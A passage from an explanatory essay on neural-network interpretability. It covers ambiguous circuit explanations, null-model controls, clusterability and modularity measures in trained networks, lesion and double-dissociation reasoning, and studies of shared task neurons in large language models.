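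They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could carry out their steps. They checked each match with interchange interventions, running the network on one input while giving some neurons the activations they had on another. If the algorithm is right, the output should change as it predicts. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match their steps to neurons.

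The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer readings, although the decline levelled off after four gates. These trends suggest opposite predictions for large models, which have many more neurons but also perform many more tasks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

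Some of these differences are less serious than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit, in which one first-layer neuron is a NAND gate (1 unless both inputs are 1) and the other is a NOR gate (1 only if both inputs are 0). Many of the readings differ only in what a later neuron would do in a case that never arises, such as NAND being 0 while NOR is 1. If we ignore those differences, six distinct readings remain.

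Even those six partly describe the same facts. Each first-layer neuron has three levels of activation, which fall as the number of inputs equal to 1 rises from zero to two. The neuron can be called a NAND gate if the cut-off is between the lower two levels, or a NOR gate if it is between the upper two. Both labels describe a neuron that counts the inputs equal to 1. But the same network had 59 circuits that computed XOR, and the choice of cut-offs doesn't explain why there were so many.

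Redundancy is part of the explanation. Suppose the adding network had a second copy of the neurons that carry from the ones, and the tens column responded the same way to a carry from either copy or both. A circuit with either copy alone would add correctly, and disabling just one would have no effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and distinguishes it from underspecification, where there is too little evidence to choose between explanations.

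Methods can also find structure in networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found places in the fish's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. At a 5% false alarm rate, 1,000 comparisons should produce about 50 false alarms.

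In a similar demonstration, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a simple classifier could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations of a language model with random weights. Different words produce different activations even in a random network, so some information about the words survives. The classifier could use that information, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network had learned to compute sentiment. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained networks, but those networks happened to compute a logic gate, so the explanations described something the networks actually did.

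*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on randomized versions of the network. The randomization should match the claim. Randomizing all the weights tests whether training matters, while randomly rotating a layer's activity space keeps the information but removes any special role of single neurons. The probability that a trained network scores higher than all of 20 randomized ones by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

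Null models don't show which of several good explanations is right. Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that this needn't matter if an explanation lets us predict and control the network well enough. That is reasonable for many engineering purposes but riskier for safety monitoring, because explanations that agree on every tested input can give different predictions on new inputs, which may be the ones that matter for safety.

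Preferring the simplest explanation would not have settled the choice in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, where many equally simple ones remained. Further interventions are more promising because each new kind can rule out explanations that passed earlier tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that when several explanations still survive, researchers should report all of them. This is compatible with pluralism, because people can choose different questions and still be right or wrong about the answers.

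A larger unit can sometimes remove the ambiguity. In the adding network with two copies of the carry neurons, disabling one copy at a time will not identify the part that carries. If the analyst treats both copies as one unit, disabling that unit stops the carry from the ones place, and the analyst no longer has to decide which copy is the real one.

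## Modules in the wiring of trained networks

A structural module is a group of neurons connected more strongly to one another than to the rest of the network. It is the closest thing in an artificial network to what an anatomist would look for. Researchers can search for modules without running the network, because the weights give the strength of each connection. Most of the basic results date from 2020 and 2021 and concern image classifiers. Comparable maps of transformers appeared only in 2026.

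### Networks built with branches

AlexNet, the image classifier that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, was trained on two graphics processors, so its developers split the first two layers into two branches that could not exchange information until the third. Training produced an unplanned division in the first layer, where one branch learned to detect black-and-white edges and stripes and the other learned to detect broad areas of colour.

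This division does well on the recurrence test. According to *Branch Specialization*, it appears again when researchers retrain AlexNet, split the first layers of other architectures in two, or train on photographs of places instead of ImageNet.

InceptionV1 has branches in most of its layers. One early layer has 256 neurons, nine of which distinguish black-and-white from colour. All nine are in the same branch, which has only 32 neurons. If the nine had landed at random, the probability of this would be:

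(32/256) × (31/255) × … × (24/248) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

That is about 2.5 in a billion. In the next layer, all 30 neurons related to curves are in a branch that contains 96 of the layer's 480 neurons, which would happen by chance less than once in 10²⁰ tries.

These odds rule out a random arrangement, but they don't show that the branching caused the specialization. The specialized branches have larger filters than their neighbours, covering 5 × 5 positions instead of 3 × 3 or 1 × 1, and larger filters may suit certain features. Voss and colleagues reply that the two layers contain fairly similar features, yet the 5 × 5 branch specializes in colour in one and in curves in the other. Filter size alone can't explain that difference, though it could still contribute. AlexNet avoids this problem because its two branches have filters of the same size.

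The researchers also chose their categories after looking at the neurons. Trying many categories isn't enough to explain the colour result, since even a million unrelated categories would give only a 1 in 400 chance of such a match. But a person who knows which branch a neuron is in may define a category to fit that branch. This matters most where the pattern is faint, as in AlexNet's later layers. Voss and colleagues saw dozens of small clusters there instead of one overall split, and they acknowledged that these might be patterns in noise.

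Voss and colleagues suggest that branches specialize through a feedback loop. Suppose the early neurons in one branch happen to respond slightly more to colour. The later neurons in that branch then receive inputs better suited to detecting colour than anything else, so training tends to make them colour detectors. This makes the early colour neurons more useful, so training strengthens them too. The loop is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition and don't test it directly.

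### Signs of the same division without branches

If branches only expose a division that would exist anyway, that division should also show up in the wiring of an unbranched network. Voss and colleagues looked for it in the weights between the first two layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. They ignored the signs of the weights and applied a singular value decomposition. This rewrites a table of numbers as a sum of simple patterns, starting with the one that accounts for the largest share of the table. Each pattern gives every neuron a score, and neurons with similar scores tend to connect to the same neurons in the next layer.

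The main pattern separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones. The second pattern seemed to separate neurons for fine detail from neurons for coarse detail. This suggested that a layer with more than two branches would also divide by detail, and a small network with four branches divided roughly this way. One branch had fine black-and-white detectors, one had medium and mostly black-and-white detectors, one had medium colour detectors, and one had coarse colour detectors.

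This is good evidence that the branches follow something in the wiring, because the decomposition suggested a result that the researchers then observed in a different network. But a singular value decomposition finds a main pattern in any table of weights, and the scores can change gradually from one neuron to the next. The result shows that colour is the main difference in how these neurons connect. It doesn't show a gap between two groups, which requires measuring how much of the wiring crosses a proposed border.

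### Measuring how well a network divides

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used such a measure. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Turn the network into a graph. Each neuron is a node, and the link between two neurons in adjacent layers has the absolute value of their weight as its strength. In a convolutional network, where the same small filter operates across the whole image, each node is a channel, meaning all the copies of one such neuron.
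2. Sort the nodes into clusters, usually 12, by spectral clustering. This method computes several scores for each node from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph. Strongly linked nodes get similar scores, and k-means then sorts the nodes by these scores.
3. Calculate the normalized cut, or n-cut, which measures how much of each cluster's wiring leads out of it.
4. Shuffle the weights within each layer at random, repeat the clustering, and compare the results. Filan and colleagues used 50 shuffles for most networks.

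The formula for the n-cut is:

n-cut = Σ W(X, rest) / vol(X)

The sum is over all clusters. W(X, rest) is the total strength of the links between cluster X and the rest of the network, and vol(X) is the sum of the link strengths at every node in X. A low n-cut means that the network divides clearly into these clusters.

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two outputs, y₁ and y₂. The weights that run straight across, from x₁ to y₁ and from x₂ to y₂, are 0.9. The crossed weights are 0.1. The natural clusters are {x₁, y₁} and {x₂, y₂}. The two crossed links have a total strength of 0.2, and the links at each node add up to 1, so each cluster has a volume of 2:

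n-cut = 0.2/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.2

Spectral clustering finds these clusters easily, because its first informative score is 1 for x₁ and y₁ and −1 for x₂ and y₂.

Now suppose a shuffle gives x₁ both of the 0.9s and x₂ both of the 0.1s. Separating {x₁, y₁} from {x₂, y₂} cuts one strong link and one weak one. The volumes are 2.8 and 1.2, so the n-cut is 1/2.8 + 1/1.2 ≈ 1.19. The best available division puts x₂ by itself:

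n-cut = 0.2/0.2 + 0.2/3.8 ≈ 1.05

The network has the same four weights in a different arrangement, but it no longer divides well. The shuffles are meant to test this effect of arrangement. In such a small network, however, the test has little power. Two of the six ways to place the two 0.9s give an n-cut of 0.2, so a third of all shuffles would match the original. An accidental match is far less likely in a network with thousands of weights.

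The measure has limitations. It ignores whether a weight is positive or negative. For fully connected networks, it also doesn't correct for the partly arbitrary sizes of the weights. A network can also divide better than its shuffled versions without dividing well.

### Some networks cluster and others don't

Filan and colleagues trained networks on small images and varied two training methods. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. Pruning gradually sets the smallest weights to zero, in this case until 90% of the weights were zero. The table gives some of the results, and its last column shows how many of the five networks trained in each way had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffles. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and VGG is a family of deep convolutional networks.

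| Network and data | Training | n-cut | Average for shuffles | Below all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Standard | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Dropout and pruning | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
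| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

The fully connected networks were reliably more clusterable than their shuffles, but most VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 were not. Of the 50 that Filan and colleagues trained under ten conditions, only ten had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles. Nine of these ten had both dropout and pruning, and pruning isn't standard practice. With standard training, the shuffles were much more clusterable than the trained networks. Penalties on large weights had erratic effects. In some fully connected networks trained with one, a few neurons became almost disconnected from the rest and the n-cut fell nearly to zero. Filan and colleagues considered these cases misleading and retrained the networks.

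Larger networks did better. Filan and colleagues examined six classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and all six divided better than at least 99 of their 100 shuffles. But the advantage was small. It was largest in ResNet-18, whose n-cut was about 7% below the average of its shuffles (7.90 against 8.51), and only about 1% in ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and Inception-V3. Inception-V3 had by far the lowest n-cut, at 2.91, but its shuffles averaged 2.94, so nearly all of that separation came from the branches its designers had built in.

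The n-cut divided by the number of clusters is the average share of a cluster's wiring that leads out of it. This share is about 85 to 87% for fully connected networks before training. For the most clusterable networks in the table, those with dropout and pruning, it is still 70%, compared with 77% for their shuffled versions. It is 10% in the example with two inputs. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". That description is fair, because these networks have hardly any separate parts by Simon's standard of near-decomposability.

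The result also depends on the number of clusters. Filan and colleagues found that fully connected networks were usually more clusterable than their shuffled versions when divided into 4, 7, 10 or 12 clusters, but with two clusters, none of 40 networks was. *KAN 2.0* (2024) used a different method, which gives neurons positions and swaps them to shorten their connections. In a plain fully connected network, the first layer's weights showed some grouping, but the overall modular structure remained unclear.

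The clustering that exists seems to come from learning. Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels. The networks couldn't learn the labels, and after pruning they were no more clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves. With only 3,000 such images, networks trained without dropout memorized every label, and each of the ten was more clusterable than all its shuffled versions. Training steps alone don't produce clusters but memorizing noise does, so a cluster need not correspond to a sensible part of a task.

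Filan and colleagues also tested whether clusters form because different parts of a network do independent work. They trained networks to give the last digit of the sum of two digits shown side by side, a task in which a network could process each half of the image separately. These networks were more clustered than their shuffles by 0.72 on average, compared with 0.11 for networks shown two copies of the same class of digit. On pictures of clothing, the two margins were much closer to each other, at 0.41 and 0.35. A second experiment mixed digits with pictures of vertical lines. If separate groups of neurons had handled the two kinds of picture, the mixture should have produced the clearest clusters, but its n-cuts fell between those for digits alone and lines alone.

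Researchers can get much clearer modules by changing the training, for instance by grouping the starting weights or adding noise that grows with a neuron's activity, as in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025). These modules arise under special conditions, while the results above concern how networks usually turn out.

### What happens when a cluster is disabled

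Even a well-separated group of neurons might have no specific function. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether wiring clusters have functions. They divided each cluster by layer and compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Matching size and layer matters because disabling many neurons usually does more harm than disabling a few, and some layers are more fragile than others.

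One test was to disable the group and measure the drop in accuracy. The other was to generate an image that excited the whole group as strongly as possible. If one image strongly excites all the neurons in a group, they probably respond to related things.

Hod and colleagues summarized each comparison as 2x/(x + μ), where x is the result for the group and μ is the average for its random counterparts. They then averaged this over all the groups in a network. A value of 1 means no difference. A value of 1.2 corresponds to an effect about one and a half times as large as for random groups, and 0.68 to one about half as large. These are the results for clusters found in the weights of the whole network:

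| Network | Drop in accuracy | Response to the generated image |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.21 | 1.04 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.93 | Not reported |

In three of the five networks, disabling a typical cluster did less damage than disabling random neurons. Hod and colleagues still consider the results positive, because a few clusters can be important even when the average one is not. They also ranked each cluster against random sets of neurons and checked whether more clusters than expected came out near the top. By this measure, even VGG on CIFAR-10 had an unusual number of highly important clusters. Clustering can therefore help researchers decide which neurons to examine first, as Hod and colleagues recommend, but it doesn't show that clusters in general are working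 parts.

The damage was also not very selective. If a cluster helped recognize only some classes of image, disabling it should have reduced accuracy on those classes much more than on others. Hod and colleagues compared clusters with random groups in 20 cases, using four ways of clustering five networks. In every case, the damage from disabling clusters was on average more even across classes. This is evidence against modules for particular classes, but it doesn't rule out modules for something that many classes share, such as texture, which the experiments didn't test separately.

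Clusters based on correlated activity did about as well overall as clusters based on weights. They did better on the generated images in VGG on CIFAR-10, with a score of at least 1.33, but part of this advantage follows from the clustering method, because neurons that tend to be active together are easier to excite with one image. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, a thesis that covers both projects, concludes that clustering finds important and coherent groups of neurons, "although not all groups of neurons found are so".

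### Boundaries in recurrent networks

Selective effects are easier to find in small recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another so that activity develops over time. In *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks*, Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to decide which of two noisy signals had the higher average. They grouped the neurons by correlations in their activity and found four modules. One became more active as evidence accumulated for the first signal, and another as it accumulated for the second. The activity of the other two followed a cue that controlled when to answer.

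When Tanner and colleagues cut the first module's connections to the output, accuracy fell almost to zero on trials where the first signal was the right answer and stayed high on the others. Cutting the second module's connections did the reverse. The network answers by comparing two output neurons, so removing the support for one answer makes it give the other answer almost every time. That is why accuracy fell almost to zero rather than to the 50% expected from guessing. The two modules don't underlie different abilities, even though the result has the form of a double dissociation.

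Since these modules came from activity, Tanner and colleagues asked whether the wiring could predict them. They began with simple layers in which two inputs fed 100 neurons. The neurons formed four modules, one for each combination of positive and negative signs on their two incoming weights.

These borders aren't necessarily gaps, though. A neuron with weights of 1 and 0.05 and another with weights of 1 and −0.05 fall on opposite sides of a border, but if the inputs are independent and equally variable, the two neurons' weighted sums have a correlation of 0.995. The borders between hypercolumns in the visual cortex aren't necessarily gaps either. The rule also becomes harder to use as the network grows, because N inputs allow 2ᴺ combinations of signs, which is 1,024 for ten inputs.

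In the recurrent networks, the weights between the recurrent neurons didn't reveal the modules. The Jacobian, which depends on the current activity as well as the weights, did somewhat better. It is a table of how much a slight change in each neuron's activity would affect every other neuron a moment later. Similarities between its rows had an average correlation of 0.4 with similarities in activity during the decision task, and 0.27 in a second task. The weights are therefore only part of what determines which neurons act together.

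The input weights were more informative. Tanner and colleagues divided the recurrent neurons by the signs of these weights, then weakened the connections inside each group. Across 100 networks, weakening a group's connections mainly disturbed the response to the signal associated with that group. This result is better evidence for a structural module than the first experiment, because the wiring itself defined the groups. Brains may show a similar pattern. In mice and humans, parts of the cortex with similar connections from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, also tended to have similar activity.

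### Communities of attention heads

Because a transformer's components communicate through the residual stream, researchers map its wiring by comparing the directions in which an earlier component writes with the directions from which a later one reads. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, did this for every possible pair of components in seven language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For two MLP neurons, the strength of the connection, C, is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Attention heads write and read in many directions at once, so C² is a weighted average:

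C² = Σ pₖqₗ cos²θₖₗ

Here qₗ is the share of the earlier head's output strength in its direction l, pₖ is the share of the later head's reading strength in its direction k, and θₖₗ is the angle between these directions. For randomly oriented heads, the expected value of C² is 1/d, where d is the width of the stream. In GPT-2 small, an early language model with a stream 768 numbers wide, this makes C about 0.036.

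Before training, about 5% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations from this chance level. After training, 70 to 89% were, depending on the model. Many pairs were more strongly connected than chance, but many others were more weakly connected, because one head wrote in directions that the other barely read. In the two models whose training Wang followed, the strong connections appeared within the first thousand steps and the weaker-than-chance ones appeared later. Training therefore separates some heads as well as connecting others, as one would expect if modules were forming.

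Wang then drew a graph of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. An earlier head can connect to a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values. Queries and keys determine which tokens the later head attends to, and values determine what it copies from them. Of the 28,512 possible connections, Wang kept the 1,051 that stood out most from others of the same kind and span. A community detection program divided the heads into five groups, and the result was stable across ten runs. Each group spanned at least eight of the model's twelve layers.

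The program may have contributed to these tall shapes. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) points out that the standard version of this method assumes any two nodes could be linked, which isn't true of a layered network. Heads in the same layer can't feed each other, but the method still counts the missing links against grouping them together. The effect is probably modest here, because most pairs of heads are in different layers.

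One community had 30 heads, including all five of the model's induction heads. An induction head helps a model continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that came next. Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 again, and measured how much better it predicted the second block than the first. Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7% of this improvement. For five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer, the median loss was 1.9%. Disabling only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, so other heads in the community also contribute to copying or can partly take over when the induction heads fail.

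This is the strongest evidence so far that a cluster identified from a transformer's weights alone can have a function. Wang got similar results in six models, although in the larger ones the community could include more than half of the heads in a layer. But Wang ablated only the community whose function was already known, so there is no double dissociation, and the functions of the other four are still unknown. A stricter control for the community's boundary would be to disable the five induction heads together with 25 heads from outside the community. If that destroyed nearly as much of the copying, the induction heads would matter more than the community around them.

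MLP neurons make up most of a transformer's components, and less is known about how they group. In GPT-2 small, Wang found 140,927 pairs of neurons with a C of at least 0.2, or about one pair in 4,400. Chance would produce about 14. Activity was also more correlated in the most strongly connected pairs, those with a C of at least 0.5. Their median absolute correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

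For attention heads, wiring and activity agree much less. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) used a method from brain imaging to compare the strength of the connection between two heads with the correlation between the sizes of their outputs across many tokens. Over the whole model, the correlation between these two measures was −0.03 in GPT-2 small, zero in Pythia-160M (which has the same shape), and 0.075 in Llama-3.1-8B. It was higher in some parts of the models, reaching 0.40 in the early layers of Pythia-160M. Li and colleagues derived the communities they describe from activity, so these communities are not evidence for structural modules.

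Shared wiring does show up in a network's activity when engineers build it in. In Llama-3.1-8B, each group of four attention heads shares key and value weights. Li and colleagues found that correlations in activity between heads were about twice as strong within these groups as between groups in the same layer.

The low overall agreement may partly reflect how Li and colleagues measured connections. Unlike Wang, they didn't divide by the size of each head's weights, so a head with large weights can appear strongly connected to almost everything. Two heads can also work together without being active on the same tokens. In the induction circuit, an earlier head records at each token which token came before it, and an induction head reads that record when the preceding token appears again. A token-by-token correlation can easily miss this connection, one of the best understood in these models.

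## Modules as sets of neurons with a shared function

A functional module is a group of neurons defined by the effect of removing it rather than by how strongly its neurons connect to one another, so researchers can look for one without studying the connections. They pick an ability, find the neurons that matter most for it, and disable them. Neuropsychologists have debated since the 1950s what damage can reveal about an undamaged system, and the strength of this evidence depends on the answer.

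### From two patients to two modules

After surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes, the patient HM could still repeat a string of six digits but could no longer form new long-term memories. KF, who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. According to the leading theory at the time, information reached long-term memory only through short-term memory, so KF should not have been able to learn normally. Many psychologists concluded from this double dissociation that the two kinds of memory depend on partly separate components.

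Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, describes three assumptions behind this kind of inference:

- The mind has components that work somewhat independently.
- Damage can weaken or delete a component, but it doesn't add new ones or reorganize the rest.
- All healthy people have the same components, so two patients can count as damaged versions of one system.

Given these assumptions, HM's results suggest that forming long-term memories requires something that repeating digits doesn't, and KF's results suggest the reverse. Davies stresses that this is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. Artificial networks satisfy the third assumption exactly, because researchers can damage copies of one network. They nearly satisfy the second, because a network doesn't relearn anything unless somebody retrains it.

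One rival explanation is that both tasks depend on a single system and lose accuracy at different rates as the damage grows. Here is an invented example:

| | Damage to the system | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 40% | 95% | 60% |
| Patient B | 80% | 10% | 20% |

Two patients can seem to show a double dissociation when one just has more of the same damage. This can happen when patient A does better on task 1 than on task 2, patient B does the reverse, and A does better than B on both tasks. Davies credits the psychologist Tim Shallice with the remedy, which is to compare the patients with each other on each task. If A does better than B on task 1 and B does better than A on task 2, different amounts of damage to one system can't explain the results.

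Even this stricter comparison does not rule out other explanations. Suppose two tasks both use components M and N, but task 1 relies more on M and task 2 relies more on N. Partial damage to M will mainly impair task 1, and partial damage to N will mainly impair task 2, even though both tasks use both components. Shallice also gave an example with no discrete parts. One patient may see well 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15 degrees, while another has the opposite problem. Both have damage to the same continuous map of the visual field.

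### Double dissociations without a module for each task

In 1995, David Plaut described an artificial network in which double dissociations arise from components that both tasks share. The network reads words by turning letters into a meaning and the meaning into sounds. Bullinaria reports in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that the network had learned 40 words and had 32 neurons for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for sounds, with layers of ten neurons in between. Ten "clean-up" neurons exchanged signals with the meaning neurons and pulled an approximate meaning towards an exact one.

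Plaut wanted to explain the reading problems of two patients. One read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, and the other read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. In the network, removing connections from the letters to the next layer mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up neurons mainly impaired the reading of concrete words.

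The network used both sets of connections for every word, but to different degrees. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that Plaut gave concrete words more features of meaning, so the network made better use of the clean-up connections for these words and depended less on the connections from the letters.

Bullinaria accepts the result and thinks the dispute is mostly about the word "module", which researchers define differently. That seems right. Plaut's network does have two parts that can fail separately, and the double dissociation reveals this, but it would be a mistake to conclude that one part is for abstract words and the other for concrete words.

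A double dissociation can also arise by luck. Davies describes an experiment in which Plunkett and Bandelow trained one network to form plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. In 126 copies, regular verbs stayed almost intact while accuracy on irregular verbs fell by at least half. One copy showed the reverse. The chance that two randomly chosen copies would form this double dissociation is about 1.3 in a million, but anyone who searched all the copies would find one. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes the same point about another network, where the apparent dissociations were just the tails of a bell curve.

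Network size matters here too, because losing a single neuron in a small network can change the output drastically, so damage can impair almost anything. Bullinaria found that apparent double dissociations usually disappeared as networks grew, leaving a one-way pattern in which the best-learned items survived longest. Bullinaria did produce a double dissociation in a larger network, but only by carefully balancing how regular the items were against how often they appeared in training, and by combining two kinds of damage.

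Despite these results, double dissociations are still evidence for separate components if they are more likely to occur in a system that has such components than in one that doesn't, though other evidence may count for more. Chater argues that each case has to be judged on its merits. The evidence is stronger when damage in one place reliably has one effect and damage in another place reliably has the other, and when researchers report all their lesions instead of only the most striking pair.

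### Removing transistors from a processor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried lesions on a system that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers, as it started the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed the processor's 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still appeared. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games.

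The transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and one game may happen to need an operation that the others don't use while starting up. A neuroscientist could mistake a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs at startup for a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording expected that such findings wouldn't generalize to other games.

The adding network with two carry pairs can lead to the same mistake. Someone who saw that silencing the ones pair spoils 47 + 38 but not 61 + 72 might report a "47 + 38 module". They would have correctly identified the pair as a separate part but misdescribed its function. Testing 29 + 15 and 36 + 27 would expose the error, because those sums also need the ones pair.

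Jonas and Kording partly blame their choice of tasks, saying that lesions could have been more meaningful if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. They also say that removing larger pieces, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions. In the parable *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist collects computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with display problems all have damage to the video card. This link is correct, but it doesn't explain how the computer works. Jonas and Kording similarly regard knowing where a function is located as only a first step.

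So lesioning larger parts and testing the network on several tasks that require the same operation should be more informative than lesioning single components and testing each on one task. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber did an early study of this kind on artificial networks in 2020. For each function, they trained a mask that kept the weights the function needed and switched off the others. They found that common types of network often don't reuse the same weights when a task requires the same function again. The adding network with two carry pairs has this problem on a small scale, because it performs the same operation twice with different neurons.

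### Forty-six tasks in six language models

Han and colleagues carried out the largest test of this kind so far. They asked whether tasks that depend on the same brain network in people also depend on the same neurons in a language model. They examined six models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, all released in 2024 or early 2025. Their 46 tasks covered four domains:

- Language had eight tasks, such as choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject.
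- Formal reasoning had 20 tasks in arithmetic, logic and computer code.
- Physical reasoning had nine tasks, such as predicting whether an object will float or sink.
- Social reasoning had nine tasks, such as inferring how someone feels.

Each task consisted of hundreds or thousands of paired problems. The two problems in each pair differed in one relevant respect and had different answers. For example, "132 − 129 =" was paired with "130 − 129 =", and a sentence in which Ali won a competition was paired with one in which Ali lost. Han and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the model got both problems right.

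To find the important neurons, they used attribution patching, which estimates what would happen if one neuron had its activation from the other problem in the pair:

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron's activation would change the model's preference for the right answer. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 after "The keys on the table" and 0.5 after "The key on the table", and its gradient is 0.4. Its attribution is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6, so replacing the 2.0 with 0.5 should reduce the model's preference for "are" by about 0.6. A neuron that distinguishes "keys" from "key" but has no effect on the answer has an attribution of zero.

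This method takes far less computation than changing every neuron separately, but it's an approximation because it assumes that the effect of a change is proportional to its size. Han and colleagues summed each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and selected the top 0.1% of the model's MLP neurons, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model.

They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. They then ablated the top neurons for one task while the model worked on a second task, replacing those neurons' activations with the ones from the other problem in the second task's pair. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks were in the same domain, and by 2.5 points when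 they weren't.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

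The design avoids several of the problems described above. Han and colleagues always tested the neurons on a task they hadn't used to select them, so a set that mattered for only one kind of sum would have had little effect elsewhere. The averages cover all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks, so a few lucky lesions can't explain them. The lesions from other domains are a stricter control than random lesions, because they disable the same number of neurons and those neurons are known to matter for something. The pattern was similar in all six models.

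The headline averages make the four domains look more alike than they are. Formal reasoning has 20 tasks, so it accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9.

Han and colleagues also sorted the tasks into four clusters by their overlap, without using the domain labels. The clusters matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 means the two groupings are identical and about 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance.

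### Could the datasets explain the pattern?

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, so their neurons might overlap because of the wording rather than any shared reasoning. To check this, Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by prompt similarity, using four different measures. The best measure, based on the meanings of whole sentences, gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.39. One based on the words' input representations in one of the six models gave only 0.04.

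They also tested whether being in the same domain still predicted more overlap after they controlled for prompt similarity. It did with all four measures, but the effect was much smaller with the sentence measure (a coefficient of 0.14) than with the other three (0.38 to 0.47), which suggests that similar meanings explain a fair part of the overlap.

The second control was GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and can't do most of the reasoning tasks. Han and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the model got both problems right, which would happen 25% of the time by guessing. GPT-2 scored 77% on language but only 3% on formal, 5% on physical and 9% on social reasoning. Its reasoning scores were below chance because it usually preferred the same answer to both problems in a pair. Its neurons for language were distinct from those for reasoning, but there was little separation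 among the three kinds of reasoning. Without the language tasks, overlap within domains was only about 1.6 times as high as overlap between them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models across all tasks.

This result shows that the datasets don't produce the full pattern in every model. But it's limited evidence about the large models, because attribution patching works only if a model responds differently to the two problems, and GPT-2 hardly did on the reasoning tasks.

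Neither control fully rules out an effect of similar answers. Many arithmetic and coding problems have numbers as answers, while many social tasks have emotion words. Han and colleagues measured each neuron's importance just before the answer, where some neurons may help to produce a particular kind of word. Their similarity measures used the prompts, so they didn't test whether the tasks in a domain overlap partly because their answers are similar. Comparing two tasks that need the same reasoning but different kinds of answer would help to separate the effect of shared reasoning from that of similar answers.

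### How separate are the domains?

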